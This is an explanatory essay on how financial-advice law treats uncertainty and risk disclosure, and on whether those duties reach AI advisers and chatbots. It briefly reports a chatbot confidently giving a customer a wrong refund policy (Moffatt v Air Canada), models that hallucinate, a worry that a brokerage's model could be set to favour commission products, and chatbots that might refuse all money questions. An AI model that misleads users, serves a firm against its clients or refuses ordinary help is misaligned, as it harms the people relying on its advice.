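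The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* says the two standards generally give retail investors much the same protection. Both require the café buyer's adviser to consider risk carefully, but neither specifies what the adviser must say about it.

In the UK and the EU, an adviser's central duty is suitability, which means a recommendation must fit the client's circumstances, goals and risk profile. The FCA's conduct rules, which share their origin with the EU's, require an adviser to know the client's experience, objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. An adviser who can't get the necessary information must not make a recommendation, so uncertainty about the client can rule out advice even when the adviser has a good forecast of the café's prospects.

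British regulators separate the risk a client is willing to take from the risk they can afford. In 2011 guidance, the FCA's predecessor described capacity for loss as the ability to absorb falls in an investment's value, and told firms to consider whether a loss would materially harm the client's standard of living. Suppose two clients are equally keen on the café, one with £60,000 and the other with £500,000. If it fails, the first has £10,000 left and the second has £450,000. Recording that the first client is adventurous doesn't make the purchase suitable for them.

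### How specific must a warning be?

A true warning can still mislead. The SEC gives the example of an adviser who tells clients that it "may" have a conflict of interest when it already has one. This is inadequate because it presents a fact as a possibility. "May" is also inappropriate when it introduces a list of every conceivable conflict, if the list hides the real ones. The word is acceptable for a conflict that doesn't exist yet but could reasonably arise.

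This guidance is about conflicts of interest, but the same reasoning applies to other doubts. An adviser can fairly say "the lease may be short" if nobody has seen the lease, but saying so is misleading if the adviser has read it and knows that it ends in two years. The SEC's interpretation cites a court decision on risk that likewise distinguished warning that an event might happen from disclosing actual knowledge that it will.

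UK advisers must explain their recommendation in a written suitability report. For many products, they must include why they consider the recommendation suitable and its possible disadvantages for the client. All communications must also be "fair, clear and not misleading", so a firm can't emphasise the benefits of an investment without giving a fair and prominent indication of its risks. In the US, the SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers' advertisements in 2020. According to Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020), the rule prohibits discussing potential benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks.

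Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to communicate in a way that ordinary customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test important communications on customers. "Capital at risk" would be an accurate label for the café share, but on its own it would probably fail the Duty's standard. The client could read it without learning that they can't resell the share, or that the adviser sees a 40% chance of losing five-sixths of their savings.

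Professional codes deal more directly with the limits of an adviser's own analysis. CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, requires its members under Standard V(B) to disclose significant limitations and risks of their investment process. They must also distinguish facts, such as "the lease runs until 2031", from opinions, such as "the café should do well". In the UK, the actuarial standard TAS 100 requires actuaries to explain the material assumptions and uncertainties in their work and the limitations of their data and models. An actuary who estimated the café's chances from 40 businesses in another city would have to tell the client about that limitation if it mattered to the result. Of these duties, those in TAS 100 come closest to requiring an adviser to disclose knowledge uncertainty.

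### May the adviser give a forecast?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, generally bans them from predicting or projecting performance in communications with the public. Until recently, its Rule 2210 allowed exceptions only for mathematical illustrations, certain analysis tools and price targets in research reports. A calculator can show that £10,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about £16,300 in ten years, because the calculation isn't a prediction that any investment will earn 5%. A broker who wrote that the café share "should be worth £110,000 in five years" would be making a projection.

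In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, for projected performance and targeted returns. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes its conditions. The firm must have policies to ensure that the projection is relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. It must also give the audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where the projection came from. A securities lawyer told Almazora that FINRA took these conditions "nearly word for word" from the SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers. According to *Marketing and Advertising*, that rule lets advisers show hypothetical performance, meaning returns that no client actually earned, if they explain the criteria and assumptions behind it.

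The final FINRA rule omits two requirements from the February 2026 draft: that brokers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, and that they tell investors why actual results might differ from the projection. FINRA (2026) removed both in a later amendment, after industry groups called the first duplicative or burdensome and objected that the second went beyond the marketing rule. FINRA argued that its general standards already prohibit unreasonable projections, and said it could not identify any case in which a projection without a reasonable basis would comply.

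PIABA (2026), a bar association whose members represent investors, objected that the amendment removes virtually all the safeguards. State securities regulators had already asked for more protection than the first draft offered. They wanted firms to check that retail investors had the expertise and resources to understand a projection's limits, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*.

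FINRA is probably right that an invented projection would still break its rules. But the requirement to say why results might differ was valuable because it would have made the broker name what could go wrong, such as a short lease. A disclosure of "risks and limitations" could mention the lease, but a firm could also try to satisfy that wording with general remarks about small businesses.

The exception will help few ordinary investors, because FINRA intends it for people with the resources and expertise to evaluate projections, and generally doesn't allow projections aimed at a mass audience. Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the February draft, noted that a broker might still be able to show a projection to a particular retail investor as part of a recommendation that meets Regulation Best Interest. If the projection comes from a third party, Almazora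 reports, FINRA expects the firm to evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supports the numbers, though generally not to verify every assumption. If the £110,000 came from the café's owner, the broker would have to consider why the owner might want it to look high.

FINRA Rule 2214, *Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools*, covers interactive tools that use simulations and statistics to show the likelihood of various investment outcomes. The firm must describe the tool's method, key assumptions and limitations, and explain that results may vary with each use and over time. If the tool favours certain securities, the firm must say so and explain why. It must also display a fixed warning that the projections are hypothetical and "are not guarantees of future results". Because this warning is the same for every tool, a client has to read about the assumptions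 to judge how sound a tool's model is.

UK and EU firms can give forecasts only if, among other conditions, they base them on reasonable assumptions backed by objective data and prominently warn that forecasts are not a reliable indicator of future performance. For much investment business, they must also show what would happen in both good and bad markets.

EU law goes further for packaged products such as funds. Since 2018, it has required the short document that retail investors receive before buying to show stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. Under the original method, the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios were typically the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of estimated returns, so the outer two marked the ends of an 80% prediction interval. The estimates relied on about five years of past returns, so after a long rise in share prices, some products showed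 a profit even in the unfavourable scenario. From 2023, the EU changed the method to use a longer history for many funds. The UK, which had inherited the scenarios, replaced them with a written description of what could affect performance because the FCA was concerned that the numbers could mislead.

Percentiles would also describe the café badly, though an ordinary share doesn't need such a document. With a 60% chance of £110,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, the 10th percentile is zero and the 50th and 90th are both £110,000. The client would see a "moderate" outcome that more than doubles their money, but wouldn't learn that the chance of losing it all is 40%.

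Restrictions on forecasts protect clients from false precision, but if nobody will estimate the chance of success, a client can't compare it with their break-even probability. The more useful rules let advisers give a numerical estimate and require them to explain what it depends on.

### Stricter duties when the client can't go back

Regulators impose extra conditions when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with shares that investors can't easily sell. In the UK, a firm that markets such shares directly to ordinary investors must begin with this warning: "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest." First-time investors with the firm must then wait at least 24 hours before going ahead. People who are neither wealthy nor experienced generally also have to declare that they won't put more than 10% of their net assets, excluding their home and pension, into such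 investments, whereas the café share would take 83% of the buyer's savings.

The strictest UK duty concerns transfers out of defined-benefit pensions, the guaranteed workplace pensions that members can rarely rejoin. By law, anyone whose guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000 must take regulated advice first. The FCA expects the adviser to start by assuming a transfer is unsuitable, and to recommend one only if they can clearly demonstrate, on the evidence available at the time, that it is in the client's best interests.

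Because of this starting assumption, an adviser who finds the arguments for and against a pension transfer evenly balanced must recommend staying. With an ordinary investment, an adviser in the same position might reasonably recommend either course. The difference is justified because a transfer is final, while a member who stays can usually still transfer until about a year before the scheme's retirement age.

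The adviser must also show the client what the guarantee is worth. Suppose a scheme offers someone close to retirement £300,000 to give up an income of £12,000 a year that rises with inflation, and an insurer would charge £420,000 for the same income. The FCA requires the adviser to present this comparison in a set format, which would show the £120,000 gap. The adviser must then explore how the client feels about losing a guaranteed income, and check that they understand the risks before finalising the recommendation. Since October 2020, the FCA has banned most advisers from charging a fee only if the transfer goes ahead.

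A fixed starting point can be wrong for some people. A member who is terminally ill and has no dependants might collect only two years of that pension, about £24,000, before they die. The £300,000 would be better for their estate, and the adviser can recommend the transfer if the evidence supports it. In 2017 the FCA proposed replacing the assumption with a more neutral starting point, but the next year it decided to keep the assumption. That was the right choice because most people lose by transferring and the exceptions are usually easy to document.

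### Liability for a careless answer

English courts can hold someone liable for careless advice even without a contract with the person who relied on it. The leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked, through its own bank, for a reference from Heller, the bank of its client Easipower, on whether Easipower could pay its bills. Heller replied that the company was good for its ordinary business, and added that the figures were larger than it was used to seeing. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

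In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that a person who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care if they take responsibility for it and somebody reasonably relies on it. Lord Reid said that a person who realises someone is trusting their judgement can refuse to answer, or can answer while making clear that they accept no responsibility or haven't made the inquiries a careful answer would need. If they simply answer, they accept a duty to take reasonable care. Heller escaped liability because it had written that its reply was "without responsibility".

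A general disclaimer protects an adviser much less today. Since 1977, UK law has allowed a business to rely on one to avoid liability for negligence that causes financial loss only if the business can show that the disclaimer is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house, who had trusted a careless valuation. The FCA also prohibits firms from excluding the duties they owe clients under its rules. The SEC sees few circumstances, if any, in which an adviser could properly use a contract that limits its liability to disclaim rights that a retail client can't legally waive, because the clause would probably mislead the client into not using those rights.

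To decide which risks an adviser must mention, UK courts use an approach from a medical case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't warn her, because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small and the doctor thought most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities.

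The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because its importance also depends on how serious the harm would be and what the patient values. It also warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information.

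The High Court applied this approach to investment advice in *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), where a wealthy couple sued their private bank over losses. The judge held that the court should decide what the client needed to know, partly because the expert witnesses had found little agreement in the industry about how to handle clients' appetite for risk. Until then, a bank might have defended itself by showing that other respectable advisers would have explained the risks in the same way. The judge also used the regulator's rules as evidence of what a skilled adviser should do. The couple still lost, because he found the investments suitable and properly explained. He saw nothing inherently wrong in persuading clients to take more risk, provided they were willing and could afford it, and the risk wasn't foolhardy.

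Under this test, an adviser would have to tell the café buyer about the 40% chance of failure and the missing lease. The lack of a resale market might matter little to a client with ample savings, but it becomes material if the adviser knows that the client needs a house deposit in two years. The test covers slightly more than facts that would change the decision, because people can consider a risk significant and still go ahead. It also leaves room for judgement about which alternatives to discuss. In a later medical case, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors can use accepted professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable.

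Advisers may also have to disclose doubts about the law. In *Barker v Baxendale Walker* (2017), the Court of Appeal found solicitors negligent for not warning a client of the significant risk that a tax scheme would fail, even though their reading of the legislation was arguable. An adviser who relies on one interpretation of a tax relief should tell the client if the tax authority could reasonably take another.

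Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine in US courts, investors generally can't win a fraud claim over an optimistic forecast if suitable warnings came with it. In 1993 an appeals court applied the doctrine to reject a claim by investors in $675 million of bonds that paid for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The sellers said in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but they also warned that it had no operating history, faced strong competition and might default. The court stressed that warnings must be substantive and tailored to the forecast, and that a vague or boilerplate disclaimer wouldn't have protected the sellers. Two years later Congress gave listed companies similar protection for forecasts accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements".

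The doctrine protects only statements about the future. If the café's seller already knew that the landlord had ended the lease, a warning that leases sometimes end wouldn't protect them. The doctrine also concerns only liability for misleading investors, so an adviser could give excellent warnings and still breach the separate duty to recommend something suitable. But it does give forecasters a reason to name the specific risks that could make their forecasts wrong, whereas in *Hedley Byrne* a general disclaimer was enough to protect the bank.

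### What human advisers do in practice

Human advisers often fall short of these standards. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors, posing as clients, to advisers in the Boston area. Some auditors described portfolios with obvious faults, such as chasing recent winners, and others described sensible, diversified portfolios of cheap index funds. The advisers often went along with chasing winners, and tended to push clients towards actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already held index funds. In around 280 visits, fewer than one in ten advisers encouraged index funds.

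Many advisers earned more from the funds they recommended, and this conflict of interest is an obvious explanation for poor advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found another, which is that advisers believed in their own advice. The paper examined the accounts of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers generally invested their own money as their clients did, trading often, chasing returns and buying expensive funds, and both groups trailed the market by about 3% a year after fees. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they weren't just doing it to keep up appearances for clients.

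This weakens the case for relying on disclosure, which can expose a commission but doesn't help when an adviser has no doubts to disclose. An adviser who sincerely believes in a bad fund will recommend it with confidence and may pass every test of loyalty. Duties to investigate and to have a reasonable basis for advice are more likely to catch this error, but to enforce them a regulator has to examine the quality of the adviser's reasoning.

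Clients are poor judges of the quality of financial advice. In 2012 Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, reviewed 64 pieces of retirement advice given to members of the public and rated 39% of them poor and only 3% good. Yet 86% of the clients thought they had received good advice.

In a 2017 review of more than 1,100 pieces of UK financial advice, the FCA judged 93% suitable but found that only 53% came with acceptable disclosure. Disclosure here mainly meant information about charges and services. The review relied largely on firms' own files, which can make advice look better than it was in conversation. The results were much worse for members of the British Steel pension scheme, many of whom had to decide quickly in 2017 whether to transfer out. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the FCA had found 47% of the advice it sampled unsuitable, even though advisers were already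 expected to start by assuming that a transfer would be unsuitable.

None of these studies measured whether advisers stated their uncertainty accurately, but they show that human advice is often poor and that clients may not notice. Advisers' duties are therefore a better benchmark for an AI adviser than common practice, which would be a low standard.

| Duty | What it demands about uncertainty | What counts as a breach |
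|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty | Investigate the client and the investment; recommend risks that the client can and will bear; disclose conflicts specifically | Advising on materially incomplete information; writing "may" about a conflict that exists |
| Regulation Best Interest (US brokers) | Understand the risks and match them to the customer's profile | Recommending without a reasonable basis for this customer |
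| US marketing rule and FINRA Rule 2210 | Explain the assumptions, risks and limitations behind a projection | Giving a projection to an unsuitable audience, or without that explanation |
| FINRA Rule 2214 (analysis tools) | State the method, key assumptions and limitations, and that results may vary | Showing likelihoods without the required disclosures |
| UK and EU suitability | Establish risk tolerance and capacity for loss | Recommending without the necessary information, or a loss that the client can't afford |
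| "Fair, clear and not misleading" | Give risks fair prominence beside benefits | Hiding or playing down an important risk |
| UK Consumer Duty | Communicate so that customers are likely to understand and can decide properly | Relying on an accurate warning that customers are unlikely to understand |
| EU performance scenarios | Show outcomes in poor as well as good conditions | Leaving out or miscalculating a required scenario |
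| UK pension transfers | Assume that a transfer is unsuitable until the evidence clearly shows otherwise | Recommending a transfer when the case is evenly balanced |
| UK duty of care | Disclose the risks that matter to a reasonable client or to this one | Carelessly failing to mention a material risk |
| CFA Standard V(B) and TAS 100 | State the significant limits of the analysis | Presenting opinion as fact, or omitting a material limitation |

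## Do those duties apply when the adviser is an AI?

The duties usually apply if a licensed firm or registered adviser runs the AI, and usually don't if the client asks a general-purpose chatbot. In the UK, the software itself can't owe a duty. Mills cites the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, which says AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A client who wants compensation has to find a person or company that was responsible for the advice.

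Suppose the café buyer loses £50,000 after following a careless recommendation from an adviser that never asked about the lease. The table shows who would be responsible. (If the advice was sound and the café failed anyway, the buyer would have no claim for bad advice in any of these cases.)

| Who runs the AI adviser | Who owes an adviser's duties | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
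| A licensed firm, such as a bank or broker that uses AI | The firm, as if an employee had given the advice | The firm; in the UK, a compensation scheme may pay if the firm has collapsed |
| A robo-adviser, an automated service registered as an investment adviser | The company that operates it | The company |
| A general-purpose chatbot that nobody has authorised | Nobody, although general negligence and consumer law may apply | The client |

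### Licensed firms answer for their AI

Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK agree that a firm can't pass responsibility to its software. FINRA restated this in its annual oversight report of December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's rules are technology-neutral, and firms remain responsible for complying with them when they use generative AI. A chatbot's answers can also count as the firm's own regulated communications, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). If a broker's chatbot sent a customer a message that the café share "should be worth £110,000", FINRA's limits on projections would apply just as they would to an employee's email.

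FINRA also warned firms about hallucinations, which it defined as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. It encouraged firms to test models for accuracy and reliability, log prompts and answers, record the model version, and have people check regularly for errors. Debevoise does not list calibration among the things to test. But a firm that kept those logs could later compare the model's stated probabilities with what happened, a comparison that few human advisers' records would allow.

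The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, similarly said in a May 2024 statement that a firm's management remains responsible for its decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers cases where staff use a public chatbot without their managers' knowledge. If an adviser pasted the café buyer's details into ChatGPT and passed on the answer, the firm would still be responsible for the recommendation.

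The UK's Senior Managers Regime also makes named executives responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run. No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change this, although many were unsure what counts as a reasonable step when software does more of the work. Mills concludes that the regime works well when AI recommends and a person decides, but less well when AI acts by itself and people only monitor it, because a manager may then struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

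Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need (Freshfields, 2026). In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which introduce no new requirements. They cover matters such as testing results across different groups of customers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA also holds firms responsible for AI they buy from outside suppliers.

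In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest in the technology they use to guide investors that put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. Firms objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, so conflicts in AI advice fall under the same fiduciary duty and Regulation Best Interest as conflicts in human advice.

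Examiners can still check a lot under those general standards. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) lists fee conflicts, complex products and AI threats among the SEC's concerns for the coming year. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) explains that the SEC's document calls AI "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term. The term does not limit the priorities to systems more capable than people.

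### Robo-advisers are already advisers

A robo-adviser typically asks a client to fill in an online questionnaire, then uses an algorithm to choose and manage a portfolio of funds. In the US, the company behind it registers as an investment adviser and owes the full fiduciary duty. In February 2017, SEC staff explained how to meet that duty. They were concerned that clients might have little or no contact with a human who could explain the service, according to Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017).

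According to Carlton Fields' *SEC Guidance Seeks Enhanced Disclosures by Robo-Advisers*, SEC staff suggested that companies tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and explain what it does. The staff also suggested describing the algorithm's assumptions and limitations, and the particular risks of relying on it, such as the risk that it will rebalance accounts without regard to market conditions. They also suggested explaining when a human might override the algorithm, for example to halt trades in a market crisis.

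This is closer to disclosing knowledge uncertainty than most of what US law requires of human advisers. An algorithm's designers can write down its assumptions in advance, whereas a human adviser may not be aware of their own. But the guidance only recommends that companies consider these disclosures, and a company can make them once, in a document that clients read when they join, if at all. Nothing in the list requires the adviser to express more doubt about one recommendation than another.

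A 2022 settlement shows that a company can mislead its robo-adviser's clients about the returns it expects them to earn. The SEC found that Schwab had told clients of its robo-adviser that a disciplined method determined how much of their money to hold in cash. Schwab had actually set the cash levels in advance so that it would earn a certain amount by lending the money out. Its own analysis showed that, under most market conditions, clients would make less money for the same risk. Three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

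Companies can also overstate how good their AI is. In 2024 the SEC fined Global Predictions for falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Debevoise advises firms to describe their AI tools accurately, partly because US authorities have brought several such cases.

Most robo-advisers choose from a short menu of diversified funds, so they never have to estimate whether one small business will survive. The café buyer would have to ask a human adviser or a general-purpose chatbot, which will try to answer almost any question.

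### General-purpose chatbots and the regulatory boundary

According to International Adviser, the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The distinction depends on what a company does, because under UK law a firm needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising, in relation to a specified product, such as shares, and does so "by way of business". The Treasury sets this boundary, which regulators call the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

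Mills finds this approach broadly sound but expects AI to strain it, and describes five stages of increasing autonomy. At the "consultant" stage, AI compares options and recommends one, and a person decides, as with the café buyer's chatbot. Accountability inside licensed firms still works well at this stage, but Mills already sees pressure on the regulatory perimeter, because a personalised recommendation from an unlicensed chatbot can look very much like regulated advice.

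This also puts licensed firms at a disadvantage. The UK recently introduced "targeted support", which lets firms recommend pension and investment options to groups of people with similar characteristics. A bank could use it to suggest an option suited to people with large cash savings and no investments. A chatbot can tell one person with £60,000 what to do with it, while owing none of the bank's duties. Firms told Mills that they can't offer similar personal help without taking on the obligations of full advice.

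The boundary is no clearer in US law, which defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of impersonal investment newsletters didn't have to register. A chatbot that asks about someone's savings and debts before advising them is not giving impersonal advice. But its developer could argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of advising on securities, even if some paying subscribers ask about shares.

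In March 2025, ESMA and the EU's national regulators warned investors that public AI tools are generally not authorised or supervised to give investment advice, may use outdated or wrong information, and have no obligation to act in the investor's best interest. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

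Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's board in July 2026. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists them, in more formal language than this:

1. Review the perimeter and adapt it if necessary.
2. Coordinate better with other authorities on risks that affect the whole system.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and adapt the rules on accountability and consumer protection.
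4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, so that the regulator can assess models used in finance.
5. Develop the foundations for AI agents that act on customers' behalf.
6. Use AI to supervise firms and markets.
7. Develop a trusted AI service, in the public interest, to help people manage their finances.

Mills's first recommendation, which matters most to the café buyer, was a review of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use the chatbots, the harm they could cause, and how existing legal tests apply to a conversation. The FCA could then issue guidance, recommend a change in the law, or leave the regulatory perimeter unchanged. Mills also suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over companies outside the perimeter.

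Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, gave the regulator's response in October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the FCA was including six of the seven recommendations in its current work, according to EconoTimes. She also asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about financial information and advice, but set no deadline. Three days later, another FCA official, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Her remarks make Mills's request for new powers look unlikely to succeed soon.

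A chatbot's developer could meet the request for disclaimers by doing much less than the Consumer Duty requires of a bank. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, quotes Rusu as wanting consumers to understand the limits of what models tell them, but a disclaimer attached to every answer can't show which answers are unreliable. A disclaimer such as "If this advice is wrong, you probably can't claim compensation" would still be useful, because most adults in Yonder's survey didn't know that they would have no formal route to redress. A general warning that AI can be wrong would add less, since most young investors in the FCA's survey already knew that.

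### An airline's chatbot gets the rules wrong

General law can still make a company pay for a chatbot's mistake when no financial regulator is involved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He bought full-price return flights from Vancouver to Toronto and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow refunds for trips already taken.

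Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

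The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, the same kind of claim as in *Hedley Byrne*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada owed him a duty because he was its customer, but it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

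Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. On this reasoning, a company can't state something plainly in a chat window and rely on customers to find the correction elsewhere. A bank whose chatbot gave a saver the wrong deposit protection limit would have a weak defence even if the chatbot had linked to the right figure.

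The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned an error that was easy to prove. Air Canada wrote the policy, so anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with it. A forecast is much harder to challenge. If a bank's chatbot gives the café a 60% chance of succeeding and the café fails, the failure doesn't show that 60% was wrong. The buyer would have to prove that the bank was careless in producing the number, perhaps by showing that it had never tested the model's forecasts against results.

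A claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would be harder still. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer, while OpenAI doesn't run the café or the pension scheme a user asks about. Warnings may also count for more. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had produced for a journalist, partly because OpenAI had warned that its output could be wrong and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the accusation. A user who believed ChatGPT and lost their savings would have a different case, but OpenAI could still point to its warnings.

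Other routes to compensation are narrow. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US users capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. UK courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers, and Mills notes that consumer law may sometimes provide redress for harm outside the perimeter. The EU's new product liability rules, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, apply to software and don't require victims to prove carelessness. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like the café buyer's £50,000.

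### What developers ask of their own models

Since the law requires so little of general-purpose chatbots, the rules that developers write for them matter more. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. OpenAI adds that this is particularly important when a mistake could have serious real-world consequences. The rule of thumb is close to the decision theorist's test, under which a doubt is worth mentioning if it could change the choice.

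In the 2024 first draft of the Spec, OpenAI also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A ranking alone can't determine how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores two points higher than a hedged right one. If a confident wrong answer scores two points lower than a hedged wrong one, the model should drop the hedge whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it scores 38 points lower, the model should be more than 95% sure. For a decision like the café purchase, the 95% threshold is much more sensible.

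OpenAI has a separate rule for regulated subjects, including finance. The model should give users the information they need to understand their situation, without making a definitive regulated recommendation, and should briefly mention its limits and when to see a professional. For the client with £60,000, the most useful answer is "not until you have had the accounts checked", but that is a recommendation. A cautious reading of the rule would instead have the model explain break-even probabilities and leave the client to apply them.

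Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people and companies from using its models to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also bar automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit and insurance without human review. A company that sold personalised share tips from ChatGPT with no licensed adviser involved would probably break the first rule. When the policy came out, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed and that it would still help people understand legal and health information.

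Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a new constitution for its models in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, and open about its confidence and reasoning. It also wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation, and treats needless caveats and defensive caution as failures that do real harm. Claude should also know the limits of its expertise, as a good professional does. So the constitution gives Claude more freedom to tell the café buyer not to go ahead yet than OpenAI's rule for regulated subjects would.

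Anthropic's usage policy treats investment advice and loan approvals as high-risk when companies that build on Claude give the output to consumers. These companies must disclose that they used AI. A qualified professional must also review the content before it reaches consumers, but people who ask Claude directly get no such review.

None of these documents sets a numerical standard, such as a maximum calibration error for financial questions, or provides for compensation to a user who receives an overconfident answer. They describe how the developer intends the model to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. A licensed firm that ignores its duties risks a fine or a legal claim, while a developer whose chatbot breaks the developer's published rules mainly risks embarrassment. A regulator might, however, treat a false promise about the product as misleading.

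### Should an AI adviser owe a fiduciary duty?

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, thinks AI can't be a trustworthy financial adviser until somebody settles who is legally responsible for it (Woods, 2026, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*). Human advisers who betray a client face penalties, lawsuits and sometimes prosecution. AI models can't suffer in the same way, so for them the principle of putting the client first "has no teeth". Lo also worries about divided loyalties. A brokerage could instruct its model to favour products that pay commission, and a general-purpose model may have constraints that conflict with what is best for a particular person.

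Lo's group is trying to design software that meets the fiduciary standard. It plans to train a model on US financial laws, regulations and court cases, which together record how people have exploited investors, and release it free to the public. Such a model might be good at recognising conflicts of interest. But by Lo's own argument, good behaviour isn't enough, because a client who lost money through the free model would still need somebody to hold responsible.

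A duty can still work when software can't be punished, because the company running it can be held liable. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. That supports relying on existing rules, which already put the duty on whoever runs the service. Mills favours keeping the current framework, and the firms and other organisations that contributed to the review mostly wanted guidance on how to apply it. FINRA's technology-neutral approach rests on the same idea. New rules for AI could also become outdated quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in the months it took to write the review.

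This is a good argument against a special duty for licensed firms and robo-advisers, because they already have one, but it is much weaker when people ask a general-purpose chatbot. Keeping the current rules also gives companies a reason to stay unlicensed, since a bank accepts liability even for a carefully checked recommendation, while a developer mostly avoids liability for an unchecked one from its chatbot.

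The strongest reason not to apply these duties to chatbots is that liability could end free guidance that people find useful. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, according to Mills. Most of those savers need somebody to explain that another account pays more, not a forecast about a café. If every such answer carried a fiduciary's liability, a developer might have its chatbot decline all questions about money, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose the most.

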